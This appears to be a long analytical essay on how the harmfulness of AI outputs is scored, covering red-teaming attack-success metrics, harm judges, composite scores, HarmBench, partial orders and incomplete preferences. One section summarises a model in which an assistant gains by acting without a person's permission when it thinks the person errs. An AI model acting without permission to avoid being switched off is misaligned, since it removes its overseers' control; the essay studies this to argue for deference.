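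A tie option doesn't solve the problem of incomparable pairs. In the extended model, a tie is most likely when the rewards are equal, so labellers who click "tie" because they cannot rank A and B move the two scores closer together, just as an even split of votes would. The coin-toss assumption is also doubtful when a panel contains two groups with firm opposing views.

Liu and colleagues take a difference near zero as a sign that two responses may be tied. In one of their examples, two answers describe the themes of *Oliver Twist*. The first briefly lists several themes, and the second discusses homelessness and poverty at more length. Ten reward models trained on the comparisons give an average difference of 0.0. The two answers may well be equally good, but the average would look the same if they were incomparable.

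### Labels, ratings and cut-offs

Many evaluators score harm directly instead of using pairwise votes. Much of the research on harm scorers comes from red teaming, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful outputs. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a scorer marks as successful. These scorers mostly measure whether an output helps with a harmful request, so they are not designed to detect a fault like the missing warning in A.

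In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested nearly 20 harm scorers. They define an answer to a harmful request as harmful only if it contains something unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for its goal. This definition combines the three dimensions without weights, because an answer that fails one condition is harmless however fully it meets the others. For each request they collected four harmful answers and eight harmless ones, including refusals, answers to unrelated requests, and answers that promise a guide but stop before giving it.

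A scorer earns full marks on a request if it scores every harmful answer higher than every harmless one. It earns partial marks if it only separates the harmful answers from refusals and other safe replies. Only the order of the scores counts, so the test can compare scorers that use different scales.

| Scorer | Result (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| AI judge, harmful or not | 0.730 |
| AI judge, 0 to 1 | 0.750 |
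| AI judge, 1 to 5 | 0.559 |
| AI judge, 1 to 10 | 0.507 |
| Best trained classifier | 0.613 |
| Word overlap with a sample harmful answer | 0.823 |

A scale with more grades did not make a judge more accurate, but the judges' instructions also differed, and that probably mattered more. The 1-to-5 instructions were vague about relevance. When Yang and colleagues took the highest rating among the three irrelevant answers to each request, the average was 4.41, higher than the 4.01 the same judge gave one group of actually harmful answers. The 0-to-1 judge was instructed to give irrelevant answers 0, and its corresponding average was 0.22. Clear instructions didn't always help. The harmful-or-not judge was instructed to treat empty promises as harmless, but it still gave them an average of 0.96, where 1 means harmful. The word-overlap measure ranked first, but unlike the AI judges, it had a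 sample harmful answer to compare with.

Every pair in this test has an intended ranking. Yang and colleagues never ask a scorer to rank two harmful answers with different faults, so a scorer could rank every pair as intended and still mishandle A and B.

Turning ratings into a success rate also requires choosing a cut-off. With equal weights, a cut-off of 3.25 separates A and B from A+, while a cut-off of 4 puts all three on the same side. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares cut-offs on one judge's 1-to-5 ratings of a fixed set of outputs. Counting every rating of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only a rating of 5 gave 1.3%. With a judge that used a 0-to-10 scale, the rate varied much less, between 5.6% and 6.2%, because most of the ratings were close to 0 or 10.

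Wan and colleagues ran eight scorers on the same 1,040 outputs, half from each of two models. All eight agreed on 928 outputs, but 918 of those were ones that every scorer considered harmless. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 outputs that a human annotator had labelled as successes.

Two of the scorers disagreed about which model was safer. A classifier found more successes for Llama-2 than for Llama-3 (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation tool found fewer (3.5% against 7.7%). The annotator found little difference (4.2% and 5.0%). Only the moderation tool's gap remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, and much of it came from the tool's errors. The tool flagged 34 Llama-3 outputs that the annotator had not, and 32 of them contained refusal phrases, mostly in reply to requests about bombs or weapons. The classifier missed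 many answers to requests for misinformation.

Other disagreements are about what scorers should measure. Wan and colleagues distinguish doing what the request asked from producing something that could cause harm, and their guideline weighs the two differently by topic. Instructions for a weapon count even if they would not work, while fake news counts only if it could plausibly do harm. That seems sensible, but only one annotator applied the guideline, and other people might draw the line elsewhere. Most studies give less detail about their criteria. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own.

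### Splitting harm into parts and adding it up again

A composite score combines separate ratings by a formula. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared this with a single overall rating. Three doctoral candidates with matching expertise rated each answer to 173 hazardous science questions. They first rated executability (how complete and workable the answer is) and net-new risk (how much it adds to what people can easily find in public), then gave a single rating for overall harm.

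The experts agreed much less on overall harm than on executability or net-new risk. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.568 for overall harm, 0.811 for executability and 0.768 for net-new risk. Li and colleagues think the experts applied different implicit weights. One answer might give detailed steps towards something not very dangerous, while another describes something terrible without the working details. An expert who cares more about detail will rate the first answer higher, and one who cares more about consequences will rate the second higher. This is the same kind of conflict as the one between A and B.

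The explanation is plausible, but the scales also differed in their instructions. The levels of the overall scale had only labels such as "minor harm" and "high harm", whereas the levels of the other two scales had full descriptions. The clearer instructions may have raised agreement as much as the split did.

Li and colleagues then combine the ratings into one score:

score = H × R × (E + N) / 8

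H is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 otherwise, and E and N are the ratings for executability and net-new risk, each from 1 to 4. Agreement among the three experts on the composite was 0.832, the highest of all, but the severity level was the same for all three, which automatically raises agreement.

The formula counts a point of executability (E) the same as a point of net-new risk (N). For a question of severity 5, an answer with E = 4 and N = 1 scores 3.125, and so does an answer with E = 1 and N = 4. According to Li and colleagues, experts differ in how they weigh answers of roughly this kind. The experts' agreement on E and N does not show that they would accept weighting the two equally.

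Multiplying by severity also adds rankings. An answer to the most severe kind of question scores 1.25 even if it omits almost every critical step and contains only common knowledge, while a complete and highly novel answer to the mildest kind scores only 1. That ranking may be defensible, but it comes from the formula, not from anyone comparing the two answers.

An average harm score combines how often a model fails with how badly it fails, so it can hide which of the two produced the score. When refusals count as 0, OpenAI's o3 averages 0.597 and its later model GPT-5.4 averages 1.440, so o3 looks safer. When refusals are excluded, o3 averages 3.372 and GPT-5.4 averages 1.783. The order reverses because o3 refused 82% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 19%. So o3 gave fewer harmful answers, but they were worse on average.

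In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly average two harm measures with equal weight. One is a rating from 0 to 1, and the other is the share of pairwise comparisons in which an AI judge picks the model's output as more harmful. The two have a correlation of only 0.41. Ma and colleagues say that combining them means a model must rank highly on both to count as robustly harmful, but an average doesn't guarantee that. A model with 1.0 on one measure and 0.4 on the other gets 0.7, the same as a model with 0.7 on both.

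An overall score can also hide large differences between categories. In their results, the model GLM-5.1 scores 0.91 for financial scams and 0.47 for dehumanising content.

### Whether HarmBench measures one thing

HELM Safety, a suite from Stanford University, scores language models on five benchmarks and averages the results. One benchmark, HarmBench, has 400 prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the HarmBench score reflects a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Models pass 67% of HarmBench items on average. Three other datasets in the suite could plausibly measure the same tendency, but models now pass 92% to 94% of their items on average, which leaves little to analyse.

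Stewart and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each item. The chance of a pass rises with ability minus difficulty, much as the Bradley-Terry probability depends on the difference between two scores. If one tendency explains the results, one ability per model should predict passes and fails about as well as several. They tested the predictions on held-out results from a dataset of 81 models and 398 items.

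Predictions based on three abilities were clearly more accurate than those based on one. The three abilities correspond to direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Log-loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 0.322 for the best version with one ability to 0.258 with three. The typical probability assigned to the actual result rose from about 72% to about 77%. Using seven abilities, one for each harm category, reduced log-loss only slightly further, to 0.255.

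Copyright accounts for much of the difference. The ability for direct requests correlated at 0.785 with the ability for longer scenarios, but at only 0.451 with the ability for copyright. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, rather than on whether it declines dangerous requests. When they removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293).

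The single score also affected comparisons between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall ability, the two groups still had different pass rates on 13 items. When they matched the models on the three abilities separately, only one item still showed a difference. This fits the idea that the single score mixed different behaviours, but they acknowledge that matching on narrower abilities can also hide real differences between the developers. The groups were small, with 21 and 11 models, and the passes and fails came from two AI judges under a strict threshold.

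### Several dimensions do not make outputs incomparable

Harm could have several dimensions and also a correct way of combining them, so these results don't show that harmful outputs are often incomparable. No single number captures both the length and width of a rectangle, for example, yet area ranks or ties every pair of rectangles. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can still rank overall safety and be good enough for some purposes, but they object to reading it as a measure of one attribute. Their data also concern patterns across whole models, which provide little evidence about whether two particular outputs can be ranked.

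Low agreement between experts isn't evidence that outputs can't be ranked either, since the experts could be using different weights, reading a vague scale differently or making mistakes. None of these studies asked individual raters whether they could rank a pair at all, or whether a small improvement to one output changed their answer.

Still, the studies give evaluators a reason to be careful with single scores. If harm had only one dimension and everyone accepted the ratings, dominance would rank every pair that was not tied, and evaluators would not need to choose weights. But harm has several dimensions, so the weights can determine the ranking even when no one knows the correct weights, if there are any.

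### Why evaluators use scores anyway

An evaluator can score 1,000 outputs with 1,000 ratings, whereas comparing every pair would take 499,500 judgements. Scores can also be averaged, which a benchmark needs to give one figure per model, and they provide a single target to optimise in training. As long as the score respects every true ranking, no output on the list is less harmful than the one with the lowest harm score. That may be all a developer needs when choosing one answer out of many.

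A formula also makes the weights visible. A rater who gives A and B each a 4 out of 5 without a formula has still weighed danger against insult, perhaps without noticing. If an evaluator publishes the ratings along with w = 0.5, anyone who thinks danger matters more can recompute the scores at w = 0.6, or over a range of weights, and see that the tie between A and B disappears.

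## How does comparison by partial order work?

Comparison by partial order keeps the rankings that hold across the whole range of weights being considered and leaves the other pairs unranked. As the weight on danger rises from 0.4 to 0.6, only B changes place among the painkiller answers, while C stays above the other three and A stays above A+.

### From ratings to an ordering

The simplest version relies on dominance and needs no weights. It has five steps:

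1. Choose the dimensions, here physical danger and demeaning content.
2. Rate every output on every dimension.
3. Test every pair for dominance.
4. Draw the ordering.
5. Read off the frontier, which is the set of outputs that no other output beats. When the ratings measure harm, an output is on the frontier if no other output is less harmful.

For the painkiller answers, dominance ranks every pair except B with A and B with A+. The usual drawing puts more harmful outputs higher and joins two outputs with a line only if no other output lies between them. C is at the top, with lines down to A and B, and another line runs from A down to A+. C and A+ have no direct line because the path through A already shows how they rank. No downward path connects B with A or A+, which shows that those pairs are unranked.

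The frontier consists of A+ and B. An evaluator looking for the least harmful answer can therefore discard A and C without deciding how much danger matters relative to insult, but needs more than dominance to choose between A+ and B.

Three complete rankings without ties are compatible with this result. From most to least harmful, they are:

- C, A, A+, B
- C, A, B, A+
- C, B, A, A+

A is above B in two of the three complete rankings, but that is not a good reason to call A more harmful, because the count depends on which other outputs are on the list. Without A+, only two complete rankings remain, and A is above B in one of them.

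Raters score each output separately, and a computer runs the dominance tests, so 1,000 outputs and two dimensions require 2,000 ratings. But the results are sensitive to rating errors. If a careless rater gave A+ a 2 for demeaning content instead of a 1, A would no longer dominate it, even though A+ would still be less dangerous. Outputs with identical ratings also need their own label, because they are tied rather than in conflict.

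### Admissible weights

Dominance cannot rank the answer that recommends a lethal dose, rated (10, 0), against the one with a slightly condescending phrase, rated (0, 1). An evaluator can fix this by stating which weights are admissible, that is, which weights a reasonable evaluator could adopt. One output is then more harmful than another if its weighted harm score is at least as high under every admissible weighting and higher under at least one. Dominance is the special case in which every weight from 0 to 1 is admissible.

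If danger has weight w, the lethal answer scores 10w and the condescending one scores 1 − w. The lethal answer scores higher whenever w is above 1/11 (about 0.09), so any range of weights that starts above 1/11 ranks the pair correctly.

The evaluator only has to check the two ends of the range of w. The gap between two outputs' scores is linear in w, so an output that scores higher at both ends also scores higher everywhere in between. With more than two dimensions, it is enough to check the corners of the region of admissible weights, as long as that region has flat sides.

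The painkiller answers give these results:

| Admissible weights on danger | A and B | A+ and B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Unranked | Unranked | A+ and B |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | Unranked | Unranked | A+ and B |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | Unranked | B more harmful | A+ |
| 0.52 to 0.56 | A more harmful | B more harmful | A+ |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | A more harmful | A+ more harmful | B |

B scores higher than both A and A+ at w = 0.4 but lower than both at w = 0.7, where B scores 2.9, A scores 4.5 and A+ scores 3.8. B is therefore unranked against both when w can range from 0.4 to 0.7. Between 0.52 and 0.56, every weight gives the same complete ranking: C, A, B, A+.

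Translating the weights into exchange rates shows how much an evaluator must claim to know. The range from 0.4 to 0.7 means that one point of danger counts as much as 0.67 to 2.33 points of demeaning content, which many people could accept. The range from 0.52 to 0.56 narrows the rate to between 1.08 and 1.27, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would justify such precision. The ends of a range may also be vague, since it is often unclear where a weight stops being reasonable.

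In the middle row of the table, with weights from 0.45 to 0.55, A and B are unranked, yet the partial caution is enough to make A+ less harmful than B. A small improvement can therefore be enough to rank a pair that was unranked. An evaluator using the small-improvement argument shouldn't conclude that A and B were tied just because A+ is less harmful than B.

Using admissible weights also means assuming again that the ratings are evenly spaced, which dominance does not require. If the evaluator squares the danger ratings and divides them by 10, as in the earlier example, A and B tie at a weight of about 0.556. That weight falls within the range from 0.52 to 0.56, so A and B are unranked again.

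### Representation by a set of utility functions

Dominance and admissible weights are both examples of a more general form. Take a set U of functions, each of which gives every output a number, and apply this rule:

x is at least as harmful as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

A set of functions can reproduce an incomplete ranking exactly, including its gaps, which no single score can do. For the painkiller answers, the scoring rules of the earlier panel's two raters are enough. One rater counts danger double and the other counts demeaning content double, and the rankings they both accept are exactly the four that dominance gives. In this sense, a partial order is the set of rankings shared by every member of a panel, whether the members are people, weightings or dimensions.

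In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) trace this form to the economist Efe Ok, who in 2002 represented incomplete preferences with a utility function with several components. One option is clearly preferred only if it dominates the other on those components.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, extended the idea to lotteries, which are options with uncertain results. Outputs are often like this, since a missing warning harms only some readers. In standard utility theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive. They also obey two further axioms:

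- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change how they rank.
- **Continuity:** a ranking that holds all along a sequence of lotteries also holds at its limit.

Together the four axioms guarantee a single utility function whose expected value determines every preference. Dubra and colleagues drop completeness, keep the other axioms, and prove that a set of utility functions then represents the preferences. Lottery p is at least as good as lottery q if and only if p has at least as high an expected utility under every function in the set. The result holds when the possible prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list does. The preferences also determine this set uniquely, in a well-defined sense.

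A partial order does not provide a single number to maximise. Several options may be on the frontier, and the theory gives no rule for choosing among them. But according to Drago and colleagues, von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves questioned completeness, so giving it up is less radical than it may sound. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list the assumption of complete preferences as a limitation of the reward functions that developers use to train AI systems. As alternatives, they list utilities that are vectors or intervals instead of single numbers. They think learning a reward function from people suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

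### How often dominance ranks a pair

The share of pairs that dominance can rank falls quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose two outputs, x and y, have ratings drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties never happen, and that the dimensions are also independent. On any one dimension, x has a 1 in 2 chance of the higher rating. Its chance of being higher on all d dimensions is (1/2)^d, and y has the same chance. The probability that one of them dominates the other is therefore 2 × (1/2)^d, or 2^(1−d).

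Ratings are rarely independent, and correlation greatly affects the probability that a pair can be ranked. If the ratings on d dimensions follow a normal distribution and every two dimensions have a correlation of 0.5, that probability is 2/(d + 1).

| Dimensions | Independent ratings | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |

Adding dimensions also enlarges the frontier. Among 100 outputs with independent ratings, the frontier contains about 5 outputs on average with two dimensions and about 44 with five. An evaluator who rates five unrelated kinds of harm could therefore discard little more than half of the list. Negative correlation between dimensions leaves even fewer pairs that can be ranked. With two dimensions and a correlation of −0.5, only a third of pairs have a dominant output. Helpfulness and safety may be negatively correlated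 when someone asks for dangerous instructions, because the more useful answer is usually riskier.

Computer programs are much easier to compare this way. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, trained small language models on coding problems that come with several tests. A model wrote a group of eight programs for each problem, and one program dominated another if it passed every test the other passed and at least one more. In at most about 1% of the groups, the programs had different results but none dominated another.

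That figure is a share of groups, so it doesn't mean that 99% of pairs were ranked. Eight programs form 28 pairs, and a single dominance pair keeps a group out of the 1%. Even with five independent dimensions, eight outputs would contain 1.75 dominance pairs on average. A more useful figure is the share of groups that have both a dominance pair and a pair in which each program passed a test the other failed. This was about 14% to 23% on two sets of problems, APPS and AceCode. On a third set, MBPP, which has three tests per problem, it was at most about 7%.

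These shares are still far lower than they would be if test results were independent. If every program had an independent 50% chance of passing each of three tests, more than 97% of groups would contain a conflicting pair. In practice, a program with a correct approach tends to pass all three tests, and a program that crashes fails them all. In many groups, all eight programs also had identical results, presumably because the problem was very easy or too hard for the model.

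Training reduced conflict further. On one set of prompts with several instructions each, the share of groups with a partly conflicting order fell from 31% before training to 0.5% afterwards. By then, in 84% of groups, every response followed every instruction.

It is unclear how far this applies to harm. The painkiller question also has an answer with neither fault, and if a model always gave that answer, the comparison between A and B would not matter. But danger and insult have no obvious common cause, so fixing one would not tend to fix the other. When a more helpful answer to a request is also more dangerous, no answer is best on both dimensions, so better training cannot remove the conflict.

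### Training on a partial order

Yamashita and colleagues made these measurements while testing a method that trains a model on dominance rankings alone. They explain the method with three programs and three tests. Program 1 passes the first two tests, program 2 passes only the third, and program 3 passes only the first. Program 1 dominates program 3, and program 2 cannot be ranked against either.

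A reward given only for passing every test gives all three programs 0, so the model learns nothing from them. A reward equal to the pass rate gives them 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which puts program 1 above program 2 even though program 2 passes a test that program 1 fails. Treating the unranked pairs as ties also fails, because if program 2 ties with both of the others, programs 1 and 3 must tie with each other, which erases the one ranking the tests established.

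The method, called POLPO, gives each program a score s based on how much more likely the model in training is to write it than the original model was. It then uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings of any length. Plackett-Luce fills first place by choosing a program with probability proportional to exp(s), fills second place from the remaining programs in the same way, and so on. This gives every complete ranking a probability. POLPO adds up the probabilities of the three rankings that put program 1 above program 3, and the sum simplifies to:

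exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₃))

Training increases this sum. Program 2's score has cancelled out, so these results provide no signal for moving program 2 up or down. The trained model still ranks all three programs by how likely it is to write them, but the results don't show where program 2 belongs in that ranking.

In a simple test, a small system had to assemble a program that printed the right output for every whole number from 1 to 60. The correct output was "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for 33, the only multiple of both. After 153,600 sampled programs, a system trained on the pass rate passed 98% of the tests on average but had a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right. Only one of five runs trained this way reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program within 512,000 sampled programs. All five POLPO runs reached that level, after about 100,000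 programs on average.

The gains on real problems were much smaller. On MBPP, a small model trained with POLPO solved 44.7% of the problems, compared with 42.0% when the same method ranked programs by pass rate. A larger model solved 67.9% with POLPO and 67.4% with pass-rate ranking, a difference well within the variation between runs. On one test of instruction following, POLPO scored 61.3%, and a simpler method that learned from dominance pairs one at a time scored 61.0%.

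So a model can learn from dominance without anyone choosing weights, and it may learn slightly better that way. But every method in these experiments aimed for a response that passes everything, so the weights affected only how the model learned to produce one. When no output is best on every dimension, the weights also affect which outputs the model should learn to produce, and these experiments did not test that. POLPO also learns nothing from a group in which no response dominates another, which could happen often with many unrelated kinds of harm.

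### Accepting "incomparable" as an answer

Many evaluations depend on a person who compares two outputs and gives one answer. Preference-based reinforcement learning, a form of reward learning, relies on such answers. The person usually says that the first output is better, that the second is better, or that they are equal. Drago and colleagues add a fourth answer, "incomparable", for pairs the person cannot rank. Developers commonly discard incomparable pairs, but Drago and colleagues argue that these pairs are useful because they show where the person's objectives conflict.

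Their model predicts the answer from δ, the list of differences between the two outputs on d dimensions. For harm, with "more harmful" in place of "preferred", each answer has this strength:

- **First more harmful:** half the sum of the differences.
- **Second more harmful:** minus half the sum of the differences.
- **Equal:** a constant α.
- **Incomparable:** γ × √d × (standard deviation of the differences) + β.

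The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its strength. The standard deviation is large when one output is much worse in one respect and much better in another. The number γ sets how much this conflict increases the person's tendency to answer "incomparable", and α and β set how readily they answer "equal" or "incomparable" in general.

For A and B, the differences are 4 and −4, which sum to 0 and have a standard deviation of 4. With γ = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 0, the model's probabilities are 78% for "incomparable", 13% for "equal" and about 5% for each ranking. For C and A, the differences are 1 and 5, and the most likely result is that C is more harmful, with a probability of 74%.

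This works rather like a range of admissible weights with soft edges. With these settings, "more harmful" is more likely than "incomparable" exactly when every weight from about 0.15 to 0.85 gives that ranking. The model therefore predicts that most people would call the lethal dose more harmful than the condescending phrase, although neither dominates the other.

Drago and colleagues also prove that the fourth answer, "incomparable", makes learning harder. It should be the most likely answer when two outputs conflict strongly in either direction, but not when they are the same. The error that training is meant to reduce is then low at two opposite extremes and high in between, so a standard algorithm may settle in one of the low regions without finding the best solution. With two or more dimensions, no model that meets their basic requirements can avoid this problem. Their bound on the resulting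 error includes an extra term proportional to how often people answer "incomparable".

People's answers also don't determine what the dimensions are. With two dimensions, the system can learn that two objectives conflict, but not which is which or the scale of the conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of dimensions predict the answers equally well. So a developer could learn from the answers that A and B conflict without learning that the conflict is between danger and insult.

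These results are theoretical and assume that people say "incomparable" because the outputs conflict. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that people may also say it because they lack information or the question is ambiguous. Developers who collect such labels would first need a way to separate those cases from conflicts.

### What an AI learns from forced choices

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that people can look irrational to an AI when they have to pick one option. In the paper's model, an AI assistant learns what a person wants from their choices and then considers a new action. The assistant can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who can allow the action or switch the assistant off.

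Suppose the assistant is certain that the action would make the person better off by 1 unit. Deferring to someone who never makes mistakes is also worth 1, so the assistant loses nothing by asking. If the person would wrongly switch the assistant off 20% of the time, deferring is worth only 0.8, and the assistant does better by acting without permission. But if the assistant is uncertain, and the action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, acting without permission is worth 0 on average. Deferring is then worth 0.5 with a person who never makes mistakes, and 0.3 with a person who makes the wrong decision 20% of the time.

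A person who cannot rank A and B but is forced to choose may pick A on one day and B on another. An assistant that assumes a single utility function can explain the reversal only as a mistake, so it has less reason to defer to that person, even though the person made no mistake. The proposed remedy is to let people select both options and to have the assistant learn several utility functions. In a worked example with two hidden utility functions, a learning algorithm recovered both from 100 choices among 60 options, up to changes of scale that would not alter any choice.

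The paper also distinguishes incomparable options from options that are too similar to tell apart. In both cases, someone forced to choose may pick at random. More time or better information might help them see a small difference, but they would still have no single answer if they faced a real conflict.

The argument about supervision depends on people choosing inconsistently, and they may not. According to the paper, a person who has to choose might combine the competing values with an implicit weight. If that weight never changed, the choices would be consistent and the assistant would have no reason to distrust them. But the data would still mislead it. If someone always put a weight of 0.6 on danger when forced to choose, the assistant would learn that A+ is more harmful than B, even if that person would have declined to rank the pair when given the option. Drago and colleagues credit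 Aumann with the more basic point that the demand for a choice conflicts with rationality, rather than the person's hesitation.

### Does choosing the dimensions bring the weights back?

Comparing outputs by dominance does not require weighing danger against insult, but someone still has to choose these two dimensions. A critic could say that this choice implicitly sets the weights that the method is meant to avoid.

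The critic is right about omissions. Leaving a dimension off the list gives it a weight of 0, and the drawing of the ordering doesn't show that it is missing. If an evaluator leaves out demeaning content, for example, every pair is ranked, and the ranking is the same as if the evaluator had put all the weight on danger.

Adding a dimension can also change the result, because under dominance any dimension can block a ranking. Suppose the evaluator adds a rating for spelling mistakes, and C has none while A has one. C no longer dominates A, although it is more dangerous and far more insulting. Admissible weights largely solve this problem. If spelling can have at most 5% of the weight, C again ranks as more harmful than A, however the evaluator divides the remaining 95%.

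A rating on a single dimension can also conceal a trade-off. A danger rating may combine how likely an injury is with how severe it would be, so a rater who gives a 6 both to a small risk of death and to a large risk of nausea has already weighed likelihood against severity. The evaluator could rate the two separately, but that would leave more pairs unranked.

Dominance does better than a score when dimensions overlap. Suppose the evaluator splits danger into danger to men and danger to women, and every answer gets the same rating for both. Dominance still ranks the same pairs as before, but a plain average of the three ratings would now count danger twice and put A above B only because the evaluator split one dimension into two.

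Evaluators can't avoid these decisions by inferring the dimensions from people's comparisons. Drago and colleagues assume that the system's designer already knows which criteria matter, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. They note that finding the smallest number of dimensions that reproduces a given partial order is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for every large case. With three or more dimensions, evaluators also could not tell from the comparisons what each one stood for.

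So the objection shows that dominance depends on value judgements, but not that it depends on them as much as a weighted score does. Once people agree on the dimensions and the ratings, dominance rankings hold for every positive weighting. If a critic thinks the list of dimensions leaves something out, the evaluator can add it and see which rankings remain. An extra dimension can rank outputs that were tied on all the others, but otherwise it can only remove rankings.

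## What does treating "harmful" as a graded predicate add?

Dominance leaves A and B unranked, but it does not settle whether either answer is harmful. People use the same word to call an output harmful and to call one output more harmful than another, and they expect the two uses to be consistent. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden describe two standard analyses of such words and argue that both face problems when a word has several dimensions.

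### Degrees and cut-offs

On the degree analysis, "tall" assigns every person a height, and one person is at least as tall as another if the first person's height is at least as great. A person is tall if their height reaches a standard that depends on the context. In the same way, "harmful" would assign every output a degree of harm. One output would be more harmful than another if its degree were greater, and an output would be harmful if its degree reached a cut-off. An evaluation that gives each output a harm score and sets a pass mark applies this analysis.

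The cut-off analysis, which linguists call the delineation approach, starts with the label "harmful" instead. Some outputs are clearly harmful, some clearly are not, and there are many acceptable ways to draw a line through the rest. One output is at least as harmful as another if every acceptable line that puts the second on the harmful side also puts the first there.

The two analyses give the same results for height, but not for a word with several dimensions. Standard versions of the degree analysis assume that all degrees lie in one complete order, so either A or B must be more harmful or they must tie. These versions don't explain where that order comes from. The linguist Christopher Kennedy suggested that a word like "large", said of a city, has more than one meaning, such as large in population or large in sprawl. "Harmful" would then sometimes mean "dangerous" and sometimes "demeaning",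 and it would make no sense to ask which of A and B is more harmful overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reply that "large" can also depend on population and sprawl together. That seems right for "harmful" too, since developers ask for overall harm ratings.

On the cut-off analysis, A and B are incomparable because each is harmful on some acceptable line where the other is not. One such line might give danger a weight of 0.7 and count scores above 4 as harmful, which makes A harmful (4.5) but not B (2.9). Another might give danger a weight of 0.4 and count scores above 3.5 as harmful, which makes B harmful (3.8) but not A (3.0). C can be ranked against A because it scores higher at every weight, so any line that makes A harmful also makes C harmful.

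The simple version of this analysis fails when both outputs in a pair are clearly harmful. If every acceptable line puts C and A+ on the harmful side, no line separates them, so C does not count as more harmful than A+. Ewan Klein solves this by drawing new lines within smaller groups. Among the harmful outputs, C counts as harmful for that group and A+ does not.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden have a more basic objection, which is that the cut-off analysis turns every conflict between acceptable weightings into incomparability and so leaves no room for "more harmful than" to be vague. Yet comparatives with several dimensions behave like vague words. D'Ambrosio and Hedden show this for "at least as healthy as" with a chain of small improvements that, like the chain of versions of A starting at (10, 1), has no clear point where the comparison changes.

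### More than one way to combine the dimensions

D'Ambrosio and Hedden's own account keeps the scales but derives the overall order from the dimensions using an aggregation function, a rule that takes how all the outputs rank on each dimension and returns one overall ordering. For a given rule, "x is at least as harmful as y" is true if the rule ranks x at least as high as y, and "x is harmful" is true if the rule ranks x at least as high as some standard.

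The context usually leaves several rules admissible. A sentence is determinately true if it is true under all of them, determinately false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. This lets us separate vagueness from completeness, which the cut-off analysis does not distinguish. A comparative is vague if it has more than one admissible rule, and complete if the rules rank or tie every pair. If dominance is the only admissible rule, "more harmful than" is sharp but incomplete. If the admissible rules are weighted sums with weights on danger from 0.4 to 0.7, it is vague but complete. If both dominance and the weighted sums are admissible, it is vague whether the comparative is complete.

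With the weighted sums, it is determinately true that A ranks above B, B ranks above A, or the two tie, but it is indeterminate which. This agrees with Broome's account of the pair, although D'Ambrosio and Hedden do not commit to any theory of vagueness.

Treating "harmful" as a graded predicate gives almost the same definite rankings as the partial order with the same admissible weights. The rankings can differ when two outputs tie at one end of the range of weights. Suppose the weights ran from 0.5 to 0.7, and A and B tied at 0.5. The partial order would put A above B, because A never scores lower and usually scores higher. But "A is more harmful than B" would not be determinately true, because it is false at 0.5.

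The graded predicate also gives the evaluator labels. Over the range from 0.4 to 0.7, A scores between 3.0 and 4.5, A+ between 2.6 and 3.8, B between 2.9 and 3.8, and C between 6.4 and 6.7. Whether an output is definitely harmful, definitely not harmful or borderline depends on where the cut-off lies:

| "Harmful" means a score above | A | A+ | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
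| 2.8 | Harmful | Borderline | Harmful | Harmful |
| 3.5 | Borderline | Borderline | Borderline | Harmful |
| 4 | Borderline | Not harmful | Not harmful | Harmful |
| 5 | Not harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful | Harmful |

With a cut-off of 2.5, an evaluator can call all four outputs harmful without knowing how A and B rank. That may be enough to decide that a model should not give either answer. The cut-off can also be vague, which creates borderline cases even for words with one dimension.

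However, labels can mislead readers about which of two items is more harmful. With a cut-off of 2.8, B is definitely harmful and A+ is borderline, but B is not definitely more harmful than A+, because at a weight of 0.7 B scores 2.9 and A+ scores 3.8.

### Support for a ranking is not an amount of harm

An evaluator might want to say more about A and B than that their ranking is indefinite. A scores higher than B whenever the weight on danger is above 0.5. If the weights are spread evenly over the range from 0.4 to 0.7, "A is more harmful than B" therefore holds on 67% of them. The same calculation gives 43% for "A+ is more harmful than B".

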